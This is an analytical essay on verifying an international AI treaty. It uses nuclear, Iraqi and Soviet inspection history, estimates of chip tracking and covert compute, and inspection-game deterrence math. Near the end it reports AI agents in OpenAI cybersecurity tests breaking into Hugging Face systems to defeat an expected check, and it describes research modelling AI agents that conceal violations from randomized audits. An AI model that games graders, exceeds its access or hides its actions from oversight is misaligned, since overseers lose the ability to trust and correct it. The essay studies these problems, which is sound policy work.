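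The model can't show which side gains more, because its assumptions largely determine the answer. Hiding can reach a score of 120, but detection can reach only 82. If the ceiling on hiding were 80, the large upgrades would put detectors back in the lead in year six and keep them there, however fast AI improved. In the model, AI also speeds up hiding smoothly but has no such effect on detection. Even the reassuring 0.3% depends on the ten-year cutoff. By then hiding is at 80 and detection at 82, and hiding would overtake detection about four months later unless governments upgraded again.

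Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organise thinking rather than a forecast. They support their rate of attempts partly by counting four secret programmes that came to light after 1991, but that count can't include any that are still secret. The model also gives each programme a single chance of detection. If the 10% floor applied every year instead, a programme that took ten years would face a 65% chance of discovery even with the best concealment. Finishing quickly could then help a cheating state as much as concealment does.

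### Earthquakes and nuclear tests

The longest technical contest between hiding and finding concerns nuclear tests. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some tremors, which would also give them a chance to spy. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

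Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs left 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union and that one of them was a test. Three inspections chosen at random would find it 6% of the time, and seven would find it 14% of the time. If better seismology reduced the unexplained tremors to five, three inspections would find the test 60% of the time, and seven would be more than enough to check every tremor. Better seismology could therefore improve detection much more than the increase from three inspections to seven that the diplomats were arguing over.

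Scientists had also found a way to hide tests. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, and his colleagues proposed exploding bombs inside large underground cavities, where the blast would press on the walls more gently and send less energy into the rock. American scientists tried this in 1966 by setting off a small nuclear explosion in a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. Natural earthquakes one-tenth as large are roughly ten times as common, so the weakened signal would be hidden among about 70 times as many earthquakes as a normal one.

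But this disguise needs heavy construction. Muffling a one-kiloton explosion in salt takes a cavity about 50 metres across, and the required volume grows in proportion to the explosion's size. A state that dug such a cavity would have to dispose of about 65,000 cubic metres of material without being detected by satellite.

Detection of underground nuclear tests improved faster than methods of muffling them. In the 1960s the United States paid for about 120 standard seismograph stations in some 60 countries. Seismologists learned that explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes that send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. They could also rule out any tremor that began deeper than anyone can drill. The monitoring network for the 1996 test ban treaty, which has not entered into force, adds sensors for sound in the oceans and the air and for radioactive material.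 Allison and Herzog note that its operators aim to detect at least 90% of one-kiloton explosions and use machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton, and a station in Canada later picked up radioactive xenon from it.

Detection of nuclear tests gained more than concealment because an explosion sends signals through rock and air that the tester can't control, to sensors in many countries, and the main way to disguise a test stayed expensive. The superpowers' scientists were also fairly evenly matched. America's better instruments made up for only part of the disadvantage of listening from outside Soviet territory. The remaining disputes are about very small explosions. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably breaking the test ban, but Washington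 published no proof.

### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before the 1991 Gulf War IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check declared material. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment at undeclared installations, including other buildings in the same complex. The inspectors' accounts balanced because almost all the declared material was where Iraq had reported it to be. Even a far more capable inspector would not have detected the enrichment work from those accounts alone.

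Iraq was also far weaker than the states watching it. The United States had the world's best satellites, but its analysts didn't recognise what some of Iraq's buildings were for. Western agencies were looking mainly for purchases of centrifuge parts, while Iraq relied largely on calutrons, bulky electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned. In Xu's terms, part of the shortfall arose because the analysts didn't know what to look for.

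After its defeat in 1991, Iraq had to admit inspectors anywhere. A defector described its nuclear programme, and American satellites spotted Iraqis moving equipment. That June, inspectors followed the intelligence to a military site and photographed calutrons on lorries while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The IAEA began regularly using intelligence from governments. It also gained a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which according to Allison and Herzog gives it wider access in states that consent.

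Iraq's biological weapons took longer to expose, even with all this access. Iraq denied having had an offensive programme, but its suppliers' records, which it could not rewrite as it could its own, showed that it had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed well under a tonne a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents, and after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August, it admitted putting them into weapons.

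Reliance on governments' intelligence also led to a disastrous false alarm. When inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, they found no active weapons programmes, but the United States trusted its own intelligence and invaded the following March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles years earlier. Iraq had destroyed some of them in secret and kept poor records, so it couldn't prove that they were gone.

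### The Soviet biological programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not the equipment inside, and even up close a fermenter for anthrax looks much like one for vaccines.

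Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, revealed the scale of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and came away suspicious, but their hosts had removed or disguised much of the evidence. Ken Alibek, the programme's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described it in more detail. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the same year. The United States led the Soviet Union in biotechnology and computing, but this lead didn't make up for the lack of access and of a distinctive signal to look for.

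One episode did leave physical evidence. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In the 1980s they defended this account well enough that several prominent American scientists found it plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues were able to visit the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip that, according to weather records, was downwind of a military laboratory on 2 April. This evidence contradicted the Soviet account, but it came 13 years later and only after the country had opened up, too late for an inspector who has to find a violation in time to respond.

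People inside a programme are a kind of sensor that no satellite can replace, though AI may leave fewer of them.

### Why war is a poor guide to inspection

Much of Geist's case depends on decoys, and a treaty can forbid them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons in ways that impeded verification. START, the arms reduction treaty they signed in 1991, also let each side ask the other, up to seven times a year, to display the mobile missile launchers at a base in the open within 12 hours, so that satellites could count them. In the Gulf War earlier that year, coalition aircrews had reported destroying dozens of Iraqi mobile launchers, but a later American review couldn't confirm any of them. The treaty made it easy to count much the same kind of target that had been almost impossible to find in war.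 But the display rule didn't help find launchers that a state had never declared.

Access also makes decoys less useful. In war, an empty building with a large power supply may attract a bomb that would otherwise have hit something valuable. Under a treaty with inspections on demand, inspectors can look inside and rule it out. A decoy still helps if visits are scarce, as in the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

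Inspectors also have more time than an attacker planning a disarming strike. Lin notes that the attacker must locate submarines and launchers before they move, so a computation that takes too long is useless. A factory or data centre stays put, and an inspector can spend months on the same records. An inspector needs to find only one piece of a prohibited programme, whereas the attacker must destroy nearly every weapon because a few survivors could devastate its cities. If a programme has 20 sites and each has an independent 10% chance of discovery, the inspector has an 88% chance of finding at least one and a negligible chance of finding all 20.

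Some of the differences favour the hider. An air force can bomb a building that is probably a weapons store, but an inspectorate needs evidence that will convince other governments. A counterforce planner also knows what the enemy's launchers look like, while an inspector may be looking for something nobody has seen. Daley warns that AI that finds more evidence of cheating during a visit will also uncover more secrets, so a host might offer fewer visits as inspectors improve. Geist and Blumenthal add that even sincere displays of openness may fail to reassure a rival that suspects an elaborate fake.

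Better sensors also mostly help the states that can afford them. Lieber and Press expect the gap between stronger and weaker nuclear powers to widen, so B might gain little even if technology favored finding over hiding overall.

Across these cases, finding worked best when many independent sensors picked up a signal that the cheat couldn't control. Hiding worked best when prohibited work looked like lawful work and inspectors couldn't get in. A secret AI project would probably be easier to hide than a nuclear test but harder to hide than a biological laboratory. It needs far more electricity than a laboratory, but a data centre looks much the same from above whatever its chips are computing.

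## Which traces of a secret AI project can a stronger AI not remove?

A secret project to train a powerful model needs chips, electricity, buildings, money and people. A's AI can write convincing paperwork for all of these. It can't run chips without power, stop that power from turning into heat, or erase workers' memories of the site. These traces help B less when the project is small, because they look like ordinary business.

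*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of an agreement that would have to cope with a secret AI project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. In one branch, a Chinese project breaks the deal. In the online discussion of the scenario, an author puts the project's size at about 500,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power), out of a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

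### Counting chips

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the scenario, sets a 98.5% target for chip tracking. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and that customers would need permission to resell chips.

The inspector takes the number of chips that left the factories, subtracts those it finds at registered sites and those it has seen destroyed, and treats the rest as missing. Even a weak AI can do this, but it needs a production figure that A can't alter. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so most of that figure can come from a source neither rival controls.

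That may not last, because China is trying to build its own machine for printing the finest circuits. Reuters reported that a prototype existed by 2025 and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, according to an article quoted by a reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion. A state with its own advanced chip factories can understate their output, and its rival would then need inspectors inside them.

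A's AI could also invent buyers, report working chips as broken, or divert chips through hundreds of small resales. Smugglers already succeed with much cruder methods. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes Chinese chip sellers who use overseas shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power and more than that of the covert project in *AI 2040*.

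The comparison slightly understates what a treaty could achieve, because American officials enforcing export controls have no right to count the chips in a Chinese data centre. But the width of Epoch AI's range is still a problem. If the parties can't agree to within a million chips on how many already exist, that uncertainty will remain under the treaty, however well they track new chips.

Technology could make the count more accurate. American authorities have hidden trackers in the packaging of some server shipments, and occasionally in the servers themselves, according to TechRepublic's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. A chip can also help prove its location by using a secret key to sign a reply to a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server's request must come from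 within 150 kilometres of the server.

The Chip Security Act, an American bill on location checks, allows 180 days for implementation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the objection that major design changes take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replies that the necessary key is already embedded in the chips. If a stronger AI helped A extract that key, a computer in the registered data centre could answer location checks for a chip that left months ago. An inspector who opened the cabinet and tested the chip would discover this without any AI.

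Even a count that meets its target could miss enough computing power for a large secret project. If the 98.5% target applied to the 200 million H100-equivalents of 2029, the missing 1.5% would be 3 million, six times what the covert project in the scenario uses.

### How long a good count lasts

Better algorithms let the same chips do more each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. If A hides 1.5% of the world's chips, it needs algorithms about 67 times as efficient (1/0.015) to match what the whole stock could do when the treaty began. At sixfold a year, that takes log 67 / log 6, or about 2.3 years.

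The table gives the number of years for other hidden shares and other rates of progress:

| Hidden share of chips | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| 0.25% (the covert project in *AI 2040*) | 3.3 | 5.5 | 14.8 |
| 0.1% | 3.9 | 6.3 | 17.0 |

Raising the tracked share from 98.5% to 99.9% would probably be very hard, and would add about a year and a half if algorithmic progress continued at the fastest rate, sixfold a year. Slowing that progress to 1.5-fold a year would add eight years. Chip wear makes less difference. A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion believes that most of these chips fail after about five years. If a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year and A couldn't replace them, the time would rise from 2.3 years to about 2.8.

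All these figures assume that the covert project gets the same improvements as everyone else. It largely would under the deal in *AI 2040*, because AI Futures Project wants all AI research made public. It expects publication to discourage companies from investing in better algorithms, so that progress comes mostly from adding chips, which inspectors can count. If companies kept their research secret instead, A's hidden team would have to steal it or reproduce it with few chips for experiments. Some improvements may also work only on a large scale. One reader estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a small project would progress much more slowly.

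Matching the old frontier also matters less if the lawful projects have advanced past it. If everyone uses the same algorithms, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips has only 1.5% of its effective computing power. The secret project becomes dangerous when the treaty stops everyone else from advancing, or when some fixed level of ability is enough to do serious harm.

Having few chips would also slow the covert project's research. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so lawful researchers have roughly 200 times as much computing as the covert project. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, the covert project's intelligence explosion would be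 about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120.

A reader complained that the covert project in the scenario takes more than ten years to do what an open race would do in one. This extrapolation predicts that it would take even longer, and the project is presumably faster in the scenario because it can copy published research. But the extrapolation goes far beyond the original estimate, and Larsen says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Their estimate of detection is also rough. One author thinks others would very likely discover a project of this size even without new technology, but is less sure of this than of what new technology could do.

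Slow detection is a separate problem when the violation uses registered chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that *AI 2040* lets an enormous stock of computing power build up. If one side suddenly turned its share to forbidden research, detection that took several days might come too late. Counting chips would not reveal the violation, since every chip would be where it should be.

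### Power, heat and buildings

Half a million H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 0.7 gigawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, but still a lot. All this electricity ends up as heat. To detect a single site of that size, B needs satellite pictures, thermal images and some knowledge of the local grid, and 2026 software would probably be good enough for the analysis. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers can't hide frontier-scale data centres because their power use and buildings are too large.

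National electricity statistics are much less useful. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers expanding two planned American sites to 7.4 gigawatts each, ten times the covert project's needs. Even that extra power would be about 2% of one state's generating capacity and 6% of the other's. B therefore has to examine individual sites.

If A passes the building off as an aluminium smelter, B can check for shipments of metal, because a smelter drawing 0.7 gigawatts should produce roughly 440,000 tonnes of aluminium a year. A could hide the project better by dividing the chips among several buildings. By the estimate in *How to Catch a GPU*, the project would fit into 5 to 50 buildings that might each escape a determined search. If A used 50, each would draw about 14 megawatts, as many factories do, and B would need a good AI to identify them.

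Construction also leaves a record. Heavy transformers, cooling plant and new power lines are hard to install without anyone seeing them from above, though A can reuse an old factory or start building before the treaty. A's AI can't change the satellite pictures that B has already archived, so B can check them again as its own AI improves. Suppose A disguises a building with the best AI of the day, and B's AI is eight months behind. If B keeps up the pace, in eight months it will have an AI as good as the one that designed the disguise, and can use it to re-examine the old pictures. Cheating is therefore riskier for A if its lead is small, because the disguise must fool every AI that B acquires for as long as it matters whether A cheated.

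This works only if the pictures contain a difference to find, and it doesn't help against a project that finishes within eight months. However, a hidden project with few chips would probably take years to finish.

### Training on many small sites

Splitting the training of one model across several sites used to be very inefficient, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites exchange compressed summaries of what changed. A 100-megabit-per-second connection, which many homes have, may be enough.

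Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modelled an evader who keeps every site at or below the computing power of 16 H100s, the level above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires registration. The evader has up to two years. These are the cheapest arrangements the model found for three targets, measured in computing operations after subtracting the losses from dividing the work:

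| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations that would give an equally good model at a single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column differs from the first because small sites have too little memory for a model of the ideal size. The largest arrangement only matches central training with the computation estimated for GPT-4, released in 2023. Algorithms have improved since then, so the resulting model would be much more capable than GPT-4.

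Sites this small can't be detected by their heat or power use, according to Rahman, so the inspector has to rely on network traffic and visits. Even after finding one, the inspector may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training run. But the more sites a project uses, the more likely it is that one will be noticed. Suppose that each site has a 0.1% chance a year of attracting attention through a burglary, a fire inspection or a curious landlord. The chance that at least one site does so in a given year is 3% with 34 sites and 99% with 4,706. Scattering therefore works much better for a small project than for a large one, at least if inspectors can connect the first site they find to the rest.

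There is still little evidence that large scattered training runs are feasible. Rahman's figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger scales, mostly with pessimistic assumptions about performance. Astral Codex Ten notes that the largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. It also cites an estimate from *AI 2040* that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. No government could recruit that many in secret, but the number of devices is growing. The scenario's summary mentions a window of about ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible.

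Rahman's countermeasures are mostly old-fashioned: whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration rules that cover memory as well as speed. Stricter registration helps because an unregistered cluster is itself a violation, so inspectors don't need to show what it was computing. However, a very low threshold would catch many universities and small firms. Forensic accounting should work better against companies than against states, since $31 million is a tiny item in a military budget and A's AI could spread it over hundreds of plausible invoices. The evader also still needs the chips, about 75,000 for the largest arrangement, and inspectors who count chips can detect that they are missing regardless of where they went.

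### People who know

Suppose each insider independently has a 0.5% chance a year of exposing the project, by defecting, talking to a journalist or boasting to a friend. With 500 insiders, the chance of exposure within a year is 92% (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). With 50, it is 22% within a year and 71% within five years.

The 0.5% is a guess, and the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that it is too high for a closed state. Vladimir Pasechnik defected 17 years after the 1972 convention banning such weapons. Even if only 500 of the programme's employees at any time knew enough to expose it, one such defection in 17 years implies a yearly chance of about 6% for the whole group, or 0.012% per person. At that rate, the chance that one of 50 insiders would defect in a given year is 0.6%. One case is weak evidence for the rate, though, and it may be higher for AI researchers. Soviet scientists could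 rarely travel, while AI researchers often have friends and former colleagues abroad, and B could offer them money and a new home.

At either rate, a smaller staff makes exposure much less likely, and obedient AI workers make a smaller staff possible. They would probably replace programmers and researchers first, who are most likely to understand what the project is for. The electricians, guards and drivers who remain may know only that a warehouse uses a surprising amount of power. That knowledge can still help B, but only if they realise it matters and have a safe way to report it. The United Nations lists whistleblower protection as a verification tool, but it is hard to guarantee when the employer is the state.

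AI could also help A watch the people it keeps. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in a CIA journal, suggests that counterintelligence services could use crime-prediction tools to work out where foreign officers will meet their agents. The article predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap and flood the record with disinformation. It recommends that American officers use AI to check whether sources are genuine and to become more persuasive when recruiting new ones.

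Insiders' claims need checking because false ones can do serious damage. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented a story about mobile germ laboratories, which the United States used in its case for the 2003 invasion. If A's AI can produce thousands of convincing fake leaks, B may be unable to pick out a real one. A tip that gives an address is more useful because inspectors can visit the site.

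A project run by AIs is also more exposed to hacking than one run by people, who keep much of a plan in their heads. AI workers leave instructions, logs and messages, and a single break-in could reveal all of them. But this probably favours A, which has the better hacking AI. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation. These would help B more if they relied on sensors and recruited sources rather than on breaking into A's computers.

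### Lie detectors and private searches

If the number of insiders shrinks, B could try to learn more from those who remain. In *AI 2040*, reliable lie detectors arrive in 2037. One author estimated about a two-in-three chance that they would exist by then in a world like the scenario's, and closer to 95% once superintelligence exists. The same author said that whether the plan is a good idea doesn't particularly depend on them. But another reply in the AI Futures Project's discussion gives lie detectors and private AI verification as reasons why everyone can be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The plan may be worth adopting without lie detectors, but that level of confidence seems to require them, private AI verification, or both.

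Existing lie detectors are far too unreliable to reveal a covert project. In 2003 the US National Research Council calculated that a polygraph set to catch eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Suppose B has a better detector, which catches 95% of liars and wrongly flags 1% of honest people, and asks 1,000 of A's officials whether they know of a covert project. If there is no project, the detector flags about 10 officials. If 50 of them know of one, it flags about 57, so B can be almost certain that something is wrong without being sure about any individual. If only 5 know, it flags about 15, which could easily result from false alarms alone.

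A can therefore protect itself by keeping the secret from most of the people B is likely to question. The officials who sign the treaty might honestly believe that their country is complying. Secrecy is easier if AIs do work that would otherwise need human staff. A could also have its AI train the few people who do know to fool a copy of the lie detector. If the detector relies on an AI to judge faces and voices, people coached by a stronger AI might be able to fool it. A direct measurement of the brain might be harder to fool, if one ever works. Baker and colleagues warn that improved lie detection is open to abuse, and a government could use it to find whistleblowers.

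Private AI verification would address a different obstacle. States refuse access partly because inspectors might steal secrets. An AI that both sides have examined could read A's budgets, emails and electricity bills inside a sealed computer and report only whether it found signs of a covert project. A would then have less reason to refuse, and B could search far more material than human inspectors would see. But the AI can search only the files it receives. A would leave out the covert project's files and have its own AI remove references to the project from the rest. The search becomes much stronger when it checks A's files against records that A can't edit, such as TSMC's production figures or B's satellite pictures.

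How much B can learn from combining such checks depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has a covert project, and each check would find it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. One clean result lowers B's estimate to about 2%. Three clean results lower it to less than 0.1% if the checks are independent, but if any trick that defeats one check also defeats the others, the estimate should stay at about 2%. A chip count, a thermal image and an interview with an electrician are unlikely to fail for the same reason, but three AI searches of files that A prepared might.

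## How much detection is enough to deter cheating?

An inspector can deter violations without catching every one. A state that expects to lose by cheating has a reason to comply, even if it would probably get away with it. The detection probability B needs therefore depends on what A would gain from a violation and what it would lose if B found out.

### The inspection game

*Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the theory to Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn, who introduced inspection games in the early 1960s with American and Soviet arms agreements in mind. In the simplest version, A chooses whether to comply or violate, and B chooses whether to inspect. If B always inspects, A complies and the inspections are wasted effort, but if B never inspects, A violates. B therefore does best to inspect at random, often enough that A would expect to lose by cheating.

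Count compliance as zero. An undetected violation brings A a gain, and a detected one costs it a penalty. If p is the detection probability, A can expect from a violation:

(1 − p) × gain − p × penalty

This is negative, so A does better to comply, when:

p > gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, B must detect more than 50% of violations to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, B must detect more than 90%. If the penalty is nine times the gain, detecting just over 10% is enough, although a state that cheated anyway would escape detection almost nine times in ten. Deterrence at such low rates protects B only from a state that calculates correctly. A state with a much stronger AI may overrate its ability to hide violations, and B can't correct the mistake without revealing how it detects them.

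*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) reaches the same threshold for an alliance deciding whether to answer an attack, but there p is the probability of a response. Deterring treaty violations also depends on the probability of a response. If B detects 70% of violations and acts on 60% of those, A faces a 42% chance of punishment, which is too low to deter it at equal stakes. Plans for verifying AI agreements often leave out the response. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, covers detection but does not specify what response would deter cheating.

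Treaties often limit the number of inspections, so A can also wait to cheat until B has used them all. Suppose the treaty covers two periods and allows one inspection, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from a successful violation. If B inspects in the first period, A can safely violate in the second. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for B's best plan, which here is to inspect in the first period with probability one third and otherwise save the inspection for the second. A can still expect a third of the gain. If the penalty is nine times the gain, B should inspect early with probability one eleventh, and A can expect an eleventh of the gain, which is still above zero. If B can commit to the random schedule in advance, A does best to comply while any inspection remains and cheat once B has used them all. A lottery in every period, with no fixed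 quota, would remove that safe period but would mean more visits in some years.

### When the prize is dominance or discovery comes late

The detection rate needed to deter cheating approaches 100% as the gain from cheating grows relative to the penalty. If a violation gave the cheater lasting dominance, B might no longer be able to impose a penalty. Unless the evidence always distinguishes violations from compliance, B can detect every violation only by also flagging some lawful conduct.

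*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic. It suggests that states would value winning an AI race at no more than about 1.5 times what they would have under an agreement, and it puts the chance of catastrophe without coordination at 10%. Defection would then look rational only to a state that put its odds of winning at 3 to 1 or better. These figures are consistent if losing the race is worth nothing, since a 74% chance of winning, times a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, times 1.5, is about 1. But the result depends heavily on the value of winning. The paper says winning could be worth 2 to 10 times as much as the agreement if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount. At 10 times, defection would be attractive to a state with only about an 11% chance of winning. The state with the stronger AI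 will also rate its chances higher, so the state that is hardest for its rival to inspect is probably also the most tempted to defect.

Even certain detection fails to deter if it comes too late. Daley writes that a regime that finds a prohibited training run after the developer has copied the model "provides information, not a warning." *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time the parties have to detect cheating. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop advancing their AI but keep adding chips, and each side's computing power doubles every six months. A secret project by the follower could reach the leader's frozen level in 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, but in 5.74 months if it began two years later.

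If the leader has a 10% chance each month of finding such a project, its chance of finding the project in time falls from 72% at the start of the pause to 45% after two years, which is too low to deter cheating at equal stakes. The leader can pay for closer monitoring, but in Gan's example the cost exceeds the value of the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan presents these figures as a scenario rather than a forecast.

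In the model, parity in computing power would also make a follower's cheating harder to deter. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A weaker follower takes longer because it gets most of its progress (81% at first) from what the leader already knows, and it has less left to learn as it closes in on a paused leader. So the same gap that makes inspection harder for the weaker state can give the stronger one more time to respond. A secret advance by the leader matters most to the state with the weaker AI, but Gan assumes a fixed window of 12 months for that case. If that window also shrank, it could run out first.

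### What an alarm is worth

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes "imperfect" inspection games, in which inspectors can raise false alarms as well as miss violations. False alarms weaken deterrence a little, because a state has less reason to comply if B might punish it anyway. If B punishes lawful conduct 5% of the time, the detection rate needed to deter cheating at equal stakes rises from 50% to 52.5%.

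False alarms reduce state B's confidence that an alarm means state A is cheating. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is cheating, and its inspectors detect 90% of violations and flag 5% of lawful conduct. In 1,000 such cases, the inspectors would flag 90 of the 100 in which A was cheating and 45 of the 900 in which it was not. Two in three of those 135 alarms would be right. If a weaker AI detected only 40% of violations with the same false alarm rate, fewer than half of its alarms would be right.

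A single alarm is a good reason to check again. If a second, independent check with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate also raised an alarm, the chance that A was cheating would be 97%. Economic sanctions after a single alarm would punish an innocent state one time in three. B could lift those sanctions later, but it couldn't undo an act of sabotage. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access.

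Governments don't always have time to recheck an alarm. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation when they determined that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command. Both accounts rely on a CNN report with four anonymous sources. If that report is accurate, an AI raised a dangerous false alarm without any rival trying to deceive it.

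False alarms matter even more under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in 2025. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance sabotages the rival's project with cyber attacks or, if necessary, missiles. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states can't observe each other's progress well enough for this. Chips and data centres are visible but can be a poor guide to progress, as American officials learned in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, having used far less infrastructure than they expected. Progress may also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to catch, or be spread across many laboratories and sites. And a rival may mistake spying on its progress for an attempt to steal its technology,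 so the spying could itself start a conflict.

In the article's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and Washington mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. Each side may also strike early because it expects the other to.

A rough calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose B thinks that failing to stop a real bid for dominance would be 20 times as bad as sabotaging an innocent project. It should then attack whenever it puts the chance of a real bid above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If B initially puts that chance at 10%, it would attack without waiting for an alarm. A clean result from inspectors who detect 90% of violations would lower its estimate to 1.2%, and B would hold back. If the inspectors detect 40%, a clean result would lower the estimate only to 6.6%, and B would still attack. An honest A therefore has some reason to want B's inspections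 to work, even if A has the stronger AI.

### How violators respond to stricter audits

A may also respond to more frequent inspection by hiding better. Gans and Holden (2026) study this response in AI agents in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* They start from an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them and kept attacking other systems to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check.

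In Gans and Holden's model, an agent chooses whether to violate and how much effort to put into concealment. Stronger audits deter some violators but give the rest more reason to conceal. Suppose B audits 20% of firms at random, ten firms cheat, and an audit exposes a cheating firm 80% of the time. Each cheating firm then has a 16% chance of being caught. B doubles its audit rate to 40%. Six of the firms stop cheating, but the other four hide their work so well that an audit exposes them only 30% of the time. The catch rate falls to 12%, even though the added audits have prevented more than half the violations.

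Rare audits can still deter every violator under three conditions: some evidence survives concealment, nobody can learn in advance whom the inspector will audit, and the inspector can raise the penalty as far as necessary. The audit probability must then exceed:

(gain − cost of concealment) / (chance that an audit exposes the violation × penalty)

The penalty includes everything A loses if a violation is exposed, and B has to plan for the level of concealment that would require the most frequent audits. If A gains 10 from cheating, concealment costs 2, an audit still exposes half of violations and the penalty is 100, B must audit 16% of the time. With a penalty of 1,000, B needs to audit only 1.6% of the time. But if A can erase all the evidence at a cost of 2, audits expose nothing, and no penalty or number of audits will deter A.

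A capability gap threatens each condition differently. A stronger AI can rewrite A's own logs with less effort, perhaps so little that heavier penalties no longer help deter cheating. It cannot do the same to satellite pictures that B has already archived, so B should base its deterrence on evidence of that kind.

A stronger AI is also better at breaking into the computers where B plans its inspections. Gans and Holden show that when a violator can pay to learn the result of the random draw that decides when to audit, deterring cheating requires a minimum audit probability that higher penalties cannot reduce. Rare audits backed by severe penalties are the most vulnerable to such leaks, because advance warning of them is especially valuable. B could protect the draw by rolling dice on the morning of a visit, though visas and flight bookings would still give A some notice.

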